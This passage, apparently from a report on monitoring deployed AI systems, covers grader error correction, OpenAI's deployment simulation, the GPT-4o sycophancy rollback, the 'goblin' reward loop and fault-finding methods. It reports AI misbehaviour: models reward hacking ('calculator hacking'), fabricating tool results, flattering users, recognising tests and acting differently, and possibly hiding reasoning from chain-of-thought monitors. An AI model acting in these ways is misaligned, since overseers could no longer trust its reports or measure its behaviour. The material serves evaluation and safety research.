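A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, works backwards from the flagged share. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share is the sensitivity times the prevalence, plus the false-positive rate times the share of clean replies. Solving for the prevalence gives

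$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{\text{flagged share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

If a grader flags 0.128% of all replies, catches 80% of the misbehaving ones and correctly passes 99.9% of the clean ones (its specificity), the estimated rate of misbehaviour is (0.00128 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 35 per 100,000. That is correct, but the calculation uses the grader's exact specificity, which nobody knows. A test on 1,000 clean replies would produce one false flag on average, but the actual count will often differ by chance.

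| False flags in 1,000 clean replies | Chance of this result | Corrected prevalence per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 160 |
| 1 | 37% | 35 |
| 2 | 18% | −90 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −216 or lower |

The correction fails because it subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. To get the standard error of the false-positive rate down to 10 per 100,000, people would have to read about 100,000 clean replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result also becomes unstable when the grader does little better than guessing, because the correction's denominator is then small.

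The formula works much better for common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the grader correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Mislabelling 3 in 94 dissimilar pairs is tolerable if a large share of pairs are similar. But if a behaviour occurred in 35 of 100,000 cases, a grader with the same error rates would produce about 3,200 false flags and 30 true ones.

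Reports should at least show this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a way to allocate human labelling to narrow that interval. When a behaviour is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so nearly all the labelling should go to clean replies.

A method that takes less work is for people to read the flagged replies. In the example, they would read 128 and confirm 28, and dividing 28 by the grader's sensitivity would give an estimated total of 35. The sensitivity is still hard to measure, because the seven missed cases are spread among 99,872 unflagged replies, about one in 14,000. In practice, people have to test the grader on known cases, which may be easier to spot than the ones it misses.

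Low sensitivity can make a faulty system look fault-free. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that checked AI agents as they handled transactions, and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and the correction can't turn a flagged share of zero into a positive estimate. A near-zero flag rate from such a grader therefore provides almost no information about the true prevalence.

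### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

Developers can make the same measurement before release. In deployment simulation, they take conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The prevalence of misbehaviour among those replies is a forecast of its prevalence in the new model's traffic. After release, they run the same graders on live traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

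Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases retrospectively.

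OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a strong correlation between forecast and live rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The median error was a factor of 1.5.

The researchers compared the simulation forecasts with two alternatives. One was "challenging prompts", OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and challenging prompts seven times. Across all 27 comparable cases, simulation was correct 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times. Simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates for six of nine behaviours. The statistical test favoured simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected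 an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the live results, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

The other alternative was to assume that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the study's primary hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. I give this less weight than they do, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour in this subset, and a developer can't know before release which behaviours will be in it.

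The results for individual behaviours varied widely.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
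| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the threefold rise in misstated tool results, which a no-change forecast would have missed. For fabricated facts, a no-change forecast would have been much more accurate than the simulation.

These rates are the shares of replies that the graders flagged, without the correction above. The same graders produced the forecast and live rates, so a close match between them doesn't show that the graders are right. But a low rate does limit how common false positives can be. The self-harm grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false-positive rate on that traffic was at most 0.0037%, far below the 0.1% in the worked example. The limit is much looser for fabricated facts, where many of the 322 flags could be false.

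The sample also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), OpenAI's own staff, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out the API too, through which other organisations build OpenAI's models into their own products. If the benefit office built its chatbot that way, none of these rates would describe it.

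Rates also varied considerably while the same model stayed in service. For the typical behaviour, they varied more between weeks within one deployment than from one model to the next, but the reverse was true for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI updated its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so the model alone may not explain the variation. A deployer who compared one week before an update with one week after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. Comparing several weeks on each side, with a record of every prompt change, would be fairer.

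Simulation is harder for agents, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the responses of software tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses.

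OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the model's testing and safety, includes estimates from production-like traffic. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.6 Sol system card came from simulation. That model took actions beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor did. The method can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so those still need targeted tests.

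### Calculator hacking

The study's worst forecast concerned a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its reward signal without doing what the developer wanted. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". This suggests a fault in training, perhaps a reward for running searches whether or not they were useful, but neither publication identifies the cause.

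For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was more than triple the rate of 11.0 under GPT-5.2. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the fault had almost disappeared.

To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because these contained the right user messages, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors in the study, including this one, came mainly from the simulation. The researchers suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the live version, and say they have since fixed this. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have cut the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

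Outsiders could have detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 using public data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and found the behaviour at a rate similar to that in live use. Williams and colleagues tested three releases this way, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

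### When a model recognises a test

Replayed conversations also look more like real use than purpose-built tests do, so a model is less likely to recognise a test and change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify conversations as tests or real use. They also searched its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying, for statements that it was being tested for good behaviour and for any reasoning about how others might grade or oversee it.

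| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions such a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

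The figures near 100% show that the model can recognise a test when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, but not that it was thinking about tests as it worked. The last two columns come closer to measuring this, and their rates for tests of scheming and reward hacking are far above those in live traffic.

Reasoning about being tested can become more common during training. In a post that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that o3, an earlier reasoning model, mentioned being tested in 2% of alignment tests at first and 20.6% later, as reinforcement learning improved its abilities and before any safety training. Safety training may not remove this reasoning. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says that some of the alignment training he and his colleagues did with OpenAI at least doubled it. It is rare in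 live use, where reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

### Graders with the same blind spots

The graders in OpenAI's study were themselves GPT-5 models. If a grader and the model it judges both believe the same false claim, the grader will pass the claim, and the measured rate will be too low. Comparing the grader's judgements with people's judgements of an older model's replies may not reveal this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing such a check for another model assumes the grader errs equally often on every model.

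The evidence on shared errors is indirect. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge replies from 15 models built by four companies, and acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". When they repeated the comparison with o3, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This is weak reassurance, because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same preferences. Anthropic's Petri tool provides better evidence, as it ranked the 11 models common to both studies in almost the same order. But a grader that misses the same share of cases in every model could still rank the models correctly.

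Graders can also mislabel new patterns of use. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's challenging prompts about hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate hateful text caused the low score, although such translations don't break its rules.

People should therefore label replies from the current model after each release, and a grader from another developer can assess the same replies as a check. For some behaviours, a simple program is safer than human labels or a grader. For example, calculator hacking leaves a record in the browser's log, so software could count the searches that contain only arithmetic.

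### Graders that read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders also see the chain of thought when they check for deceptive behaviours. They need it to identify fabricated facts, which are things the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they aren't. If a later model stopped writing down such doubts, its measured rate of fabrication would fall even if it deceived users just as often.

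Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a test that tempts a model to falsify records. The share of samples in which o3 reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% late in its reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released version, and its misconduct rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

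Graders can judge some behaviours without seeing the model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from graders in their WildChat tests, the average error for the deceptive group rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding the reasoning worsened the forecasts for concealed uncertainty most, making their errors about three times as large.

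OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tests how far monitors can rely on a model's reasoning. In results updated in April 2026, GPT-5.4's reasoning was somewhat less informative to a monitor than GPT-5's, but slightly more informative than GPT-5.2's. OpenAI attributes much of the decline on two groups of tests to disagreements between its monitor and its answer grader, and has withdrawn both groups until it can improve them. GPT-5.4 also showed little ability to disguise its reasoning on request. When told to reason in a particular way, such as without certain keywords, it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

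For each release, developers should publish misbehaviour rates from graders that see the reasoning and from graders that see only the replies and tool records. If only the first rate falls, the model may be misbehaving as often as before but no longer expressing doubt in its reasoning.

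## How are failures found that nobody thought to look for?

Users, employees and outsiders often discover new kinds of failure by noticing something odd. Software can also search errors or conversations for patterns, but people still have to decide what the patterns mean. Graders and alarms are not enough because they only measure behaviours and rates that somebody has already chosen.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

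In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT. The update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

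The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and released the update.

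The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for replies that earned good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in such a trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a reply in which it called a joke plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius". According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

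By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then announced that, from then on, it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when they were hard to measure and the A/B results looked good. It would also test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticised the company for releasing the update despite issues it had recognised. The criticism is fair insofar as testers had been uneasy, though nobody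 had identified sycophancy as the reason.

### Did the changes work?

Sycophancy seems to have fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model on a fixed set of test messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early live trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are the company's own preliminary figures. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so if the tests score replies in a similar way, part of the drop may come from the model learning to produce replies that score well, even if they still flatter people.

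The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, thought the faster model's sycophancy "still isn't great". Another post in the series argues that training against obvious flattery may produce subtler flattery, which users would be less likely to report. OpenAI has since extended the work to emotional distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an October 2025 update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

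None of this shows that the new release process would catch an unfamiliar fault, because OpenAI already knew what to measure. Later models still reached users with faults, including calculator hacking and overuse of words such as "goblin", which users and staff noticed first. Better evidence would be a release that OpenAI held back because testers felt uneasy even though the measurements looked good.

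### What a single complaint can't show

Complaints work well for finding behaviour that is odd and visible. Anyone who reads a chatbot reply describing a plan to sell excrement as genius can tell from that conversation alone that something is wrong. Like appeals, complaints rarely reveal plausible errors or mistakes that benefit the person affected.

Discrimination is especially hard to see from one case. At the benefit office, a wrongly flagged applicant knows only that an officer checked and cleared their application, which happens to hundreds of other people each week. Officers see more cases, but not enough to notice the difference in rates. Among 20 false flags an officer clears, one or two will typically come from the group the model treats worse, when one would be expected if the rates were equal. An officer is more likely to notice a possible cause, such as a field that is always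 blank on one kind of form.

Somebody has to collect complaints and count them to find a pattern. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) sets out three requirements for a reporting scheme: people report their experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and the results can lead to action. The administrator could be the company that runs the system or an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

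### Turning complaints into evidence

The first step is to sort the complaints into defined categories. Two people should sort some of them independently to check that the definitions are clear. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) did something similar at Meta with coding agents, which are language models that write and edit software. They read hundreds of sessions that engineers had marked "Dislike" and identified three main kinds of fault: departures from the user's instructions, reasoning problems such as endless loops, and repeated failures to use tools correctly.

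The researchers then looked for these faults in about 42,900 randomly sampled sessions from five weeks of use, whether or not users had complained. Graders flagged 29% of the sessions. The agent had failed to follow instructions in 16% and repeatedly misused tools in 14%. These rates are approximate because the researchers required only 80% of a grader's flags to be right. The approach could also miss faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, because all its categories come from sessions that users disliked.

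Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare complaints across groups by checking a group's share of the complaints against its share of the people who use the system. Suppose that a group submits 5% of the benefit office's applications, and that 10% of falsely flagged applicants outside the group complain, an average of 47.5 complaints a week. The table shows how the result depends on the group's willingness to complain.

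| Group's false flags a week | Share of them that lead to a complaint | Group's complaints a week | Group's share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 7.8% |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 4.0% |
| 25 (no fault) | 20% | 5 | 9.5% |

If everyone is equally willing to complain, the group's share of complaints is 1.55 times its share of applications, which correctly reflects that its members are falsely flagged at 1.55 times the average rate. If group members are half as likely to complain, perhaps because they distrust the office, the complaint figures no longer show the fault. If they are twice as likely to complain, the figures make a fair model look biased.

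Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this. Let β be the group's share of complaints divided by its share of users, and let *b* be the largest plausible ratio between the group's number of complaints per harmful event and the average number. Then

$$\text{relative risk}\ge\frac{\beta}{b}$$

where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. With a β of 1.55 and a *b* of 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.24 times the average. The office would have to estimate *b* from another source, such as a survey of people it knows were falsely flagged. It would also need patience. With everyone complaining at the 10% rate, the excess would take about 11 weeks to reach three standard errors.

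The researchers tested their method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used a betting test to compare 29 groups by age and sex. It identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before published studies had confirmed the pattern. But someone first had to know to count myocarditis, and that clue came from doctors' accounts of individual patients.

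They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals. The betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on who complained, to find a group with at least a 20% excess of complaints. When the threshold was 80%, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. Finding even a large disparity this way could therefore take a long time if few people complain.

### What outsiders add

Outsiders can sometimes make comparisons that no complainant could. The mortgage simulation used data from an investigation by The Markup, an American news organisation. Its reporters analysed records of 2019 loan applications and found large racial disparities in approvals, even after allowing for applicants' finances. They could do this because a US agency collects these records from lenders and publishes them. Where no such records exist, an outside auditor needs access from the deployer or has to submit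 test cases.

Public databases of AI incidents contain much less information about any one system. Dai and colleagues say these are often catalogues of accidents that focus on one-off, large-scale events. A chatbot's bizarre reply makes a better news story than a small excess of false flags, so the entries are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. Readers can also rarely calculate a failure rate from them, because that requires the number of times people used the system without incident.

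An incident database is more useful as a source of ideas. A deployer can read what went wrong in similar systems and check its own for the same failures. The benefit office might learn that another agency's software dropped a field from one form, and then compare its own forms.

### Grouping a predictive model's errors

When a predictive model's inputs are records with named fields, software can calculate the error rate for every combination of field values. Images have no such fields, so a program must first group similar images, as with the X-rays in Bissoto and colleagues' study, and then find the groups where the model does badly. To be useful, a group also needs a description that a person can understand.

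Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an influential method with three steps:

1. Convert each input into a list of numbers, using a network trained on pairs of inputs and text. Similar inputs get similar numbers, and so does a phrase that describes them.
2. Group inputs that are similar and for which the model makes similar errors.
3. Describe each group with the phrases whose numbers are closest to it.

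Researchers tested Domino, a method for finding groups of inputs on which a model performs poorly, in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contained at least one known weak group. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer, and others had unreliable labels. Domino found the weak groups in only 36% of the settings, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It produced the exact name of the group in 35%.

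Later methods do better on such tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a method that outperformed Domino on 886 public test settings. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing language-model systems, describes another successor to Domino called LADDER. LADDER retrieves sentences about features linked to errors, then collects the images that lack those features.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then chooses its answer from those predictions alone. The method groups errors that come from similar mistakes about concepts. The researchers tested it on four image datasets with known weak groups, examining the ten cases that best represented each group it found. On average, 78% to 100% of those cases belonged to the matching weak group, compared with 41% to 86% for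 Domino on the same models.

These percentages can't be compared with Domino's earlier 36%, which is the share of settings where it succeeded. They also leave out false leads, because each known group is scored only against the most similar group the method found. An engineer who didn't already know the groups would have to examine the others too. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers seldom report the share of faults found because a method may split one fault into several groups or merge two, so the result depends on what counts as a match.

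The method did produce an explanation that a person might have missed. One of its test models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background usually matched the kind of bird. One group of errors came mainly from land birds that the model classed as medium-sized, because 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. A person might have guessed that the model failed whenever a land bird appeared near water, but it classified about 80% of those birds correctly. However, the method can name a cause, such as a grey margin, only if someone has supplied a list of concepts that covers it.

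All these methods require knowing which answers were wrong, so at the benefit office a search for missed faults would depend on the random audit sample.

### Clustering conversations

Language models produce too much text for people to read, and much of it is private. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe, uses language models to summarise conversations and find common patterns. It works as follows:

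1. A model extracts details from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user requested, and leaves out private information.
2. Software converts one of these details into numbers and groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary.
4. The software arranges the clusters from broad to specific, so that an analyst can explore them without choosing a topic in advance.

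To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters that represent too few people or conversations, and a model checks the summaries for personal details. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen problems before the 2024 US elections and when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The published cases mostly concern misuse, such as networks of accounts that produced spam. The case closest to a model fault involved the safety classifiers, separate models that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where those scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons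 & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Grouping conversations by topic is a poor way to find faults in a model's replies, because a fault such as inventing quotations could be scattered across hundreds of topics. An analyst could instead have a model list anything the assistant did that the user had not asked for, and cluster those answers. Even then, rare behaviours may not form a cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of Clio's minimum cluster size. With that minimum, a fault in 35 of 100,000 conversations would be left out of the results. Anthropic removes the minimum for safety investigations and restricts who can see the results.

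*CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from such summaries. *Urania* (2025) uses differential privacy, a formal guarantee that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. The guarantee protects single conversations rather than everything a user has written, and the same limit makes very rare behaviour harder to see.

### Models that propose what to look for

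An auditing model can read a sample of text and list anything that looks wrong, without being told which behaviour to look for. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) applies this to training data. GPT-5 reads 100 to 200 examples from a set of 1,000, describes patterns that could teach a model to misbehave, and estimates how common they are. It also looks for triggers, such as a rare word that changes how the assistant responds.

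A random sample can miss an uncommon pattern entirely. If a pattern appears in 10 of 1,000 examples, a random sample of 200 has about an 11% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 100 has about a 35% chance.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests a related skill. Researchers give a model a hidden bad behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. The researchers can check the auditors' answers because they planted the behaviour, but planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than accidental faults. Neither test uses live traffic, but a deployer could give an auditing model a random sample of real conversations and treat the patterns it proposes as leads for people to investigate.

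### Why a pattern needs fresh data

Searching more groups produces more false alarms, and a search can cover thousands. With 20 yes-or-no fields, the benefit office could form 760 groups from pairs of fields and 9,120 from sets of three. Suppose it examines 1,000 groups of 500 applications, all with a true false-flag rate of 5%, and their results vary independently. The worst group would typically have a measured rate of a little over 8%, and would look as bad as the group that the model really does treat worse.

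The office can't use the same data to tell a real fault from chance, because it picked the group for its high rate. It should write down the group's definition and then measure the rate in applications that weren't used in the search. Among 500 new applications, the group with the real fault would be at least two standard errors above 5% about 80% of the time, while a group that had only looked bad by chance would be that high about 3% of the time. If the office tests 20 suspicious groups this way, it needs to correct for 20 comparisons instead of 1,000, which lowers the threshold from about 3.9 standard errors to 2.8.

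Eyuboglu and colleagues let Domino form its groups on one set of data and scored them on another. The deployer of a language model should similarly turn a complaint or cluster into a written definition, then measure how often replies in a new random sample fit it. Tamkin and colleagues also treat Clio's results as leads to check further before anyone acts on them.

When a fault is urgent, there may not be time to collect fresh data. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's system prompt within days, since it could easily have reversed the change if the complaints had proved unrepresentative. Fresh data matter more before a deployer retrains a model or claims that the model treats a group unfairly.

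## How is a behaviour traced to its cause?

Once fresh data confirm a fault, investigators need to find its cause, because each cause needs a different repair. Retraining can correct a habit the model learned in training, but not a fault in the software that runs it. Some checks take hours and others take weeks of computing, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones.

### Five possible causes

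The table lists the main possible causes, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest. Serving software runs a finished model and delivers its output. A reference copy is the same model running on simpler software that engineers have verified.

| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Changed users or inputs | Replay older inputs on the current version | Older inputs still get normal results |
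| Changed instructions or settings | Read the change log, then undo one change at a time | Undoing one change stops the behaviour |
| Serving software | Send the same inputs to the live system and a reference copy | Only the live system misbehaves |
| Reward signal | Compare the training scores of outputs with and without the behaviour | Outputs with the behaviour score higher |
| Training data or labels | Search the data, then retrain without the suspect part | The retrained model no longer misbehaves |

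A change log lists possible causes, but several changes can fall in the same week. Suppose the share of bad replies from a benefit office's chatbot rises from 1% to 3% in a week when the office installs a new version and a new law takes effect. The office can separate the effects of the two changes by running questions from before and after that week through both versions.

| | Last month's questions | This week's questions |
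|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| New version | 1.1% | 3.0% |

With these results, the new questions account for nearly all of the rise, and reinstalling the old version would barely help. The office can run this test only if it has kept the old version. It should also run each question several times, because replies vary.

Splitting the live results into groups can explain a fault that has been present since release, which this comparison cannot. For example, the office could break down a typical week's false flags by the form applicants used.

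| | Applications | False flags | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, suspect form | 200 | 26 | 13% |
| Group, other forms | 300 | 14 | 4.7% |
| Everyone else, suspect form | 500 | 65 | 13% |
| Everyone else, other forms | 9,000 | 410 | 4.6% |

People who use the same form have about the same rate, whether or not they belong to the group. The group's overall rate is 8% because its members use the suspect form more often. An engineer can then compare completed forms with the records that reach the model and look for a lost field. If the group's rate were 8% on every form, biased labels or too few training examples would be more likely. To help tell those apart, reviewers could independently decide a sample of the old training cases again. They should disagree with the old labels more often for the group than for other people only if the labels were biased.

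The most direct way to test whether training data caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without the suspect data. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change a model's behaviour, so the developer needs to train several copies with the suspect data and several without it.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that used several of these checks. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked them to include both in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

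GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, which both users and staff noticed. This time staff split the traffic by the personality users had chosen in ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy replies contained about 78 times as many mentions per reply as other replies. A general internet fashion was an unlikely explanation, because it should have affected all the personalities more evenly.

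The split located the behaviour but did not fully explain it. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language, which could account for some of the mentions of goblins, but the mentions seemed to be increasing from one model to the next. Staff suspected that training was amplifying the behaviour. They used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

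Comparing outputs for the same task ensures that the difference in reward isn't due to some tasks calling for goblins. The outputs with goblins may still have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, rather than because of the words themselves. Training would make the words more common in either case, so the distinction hardly matters for explaining the habit.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the words also appeared without them. Staff tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, which suggests that the habit spread from responses with the instructions to those without. OpenAI also describes a loop that could reinforce the habit. Reinforcement learning rewards playful outputs, some of which contain the words. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as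 examples for later training, which makes the model still more likely to produce the words. A search of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 found many with "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other suspect words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention these or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports.

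The fall in March confirms that the Nerdy instructions brought out the behaviour in live use. It is weaker evidence about the reward's role, because withdrawing a personality doesn't change what a model has already learned. Training otherwise identical models with and without the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI's account doesn't include one. The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the loop, since the words were in its training examples.

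### When the model is sound but the software is not

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse replies for reasons unrelated to their training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in its serving software:

- From 5 August, the software sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.
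- From 25 August, an error on some servers occasionally made very unlikely text probable. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in replies to English questions, and computer code could contain obvious mistakes.
- A change to the way the software chose each next fragment of text exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The software sometimes discarded the most probable fragment.

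The first fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

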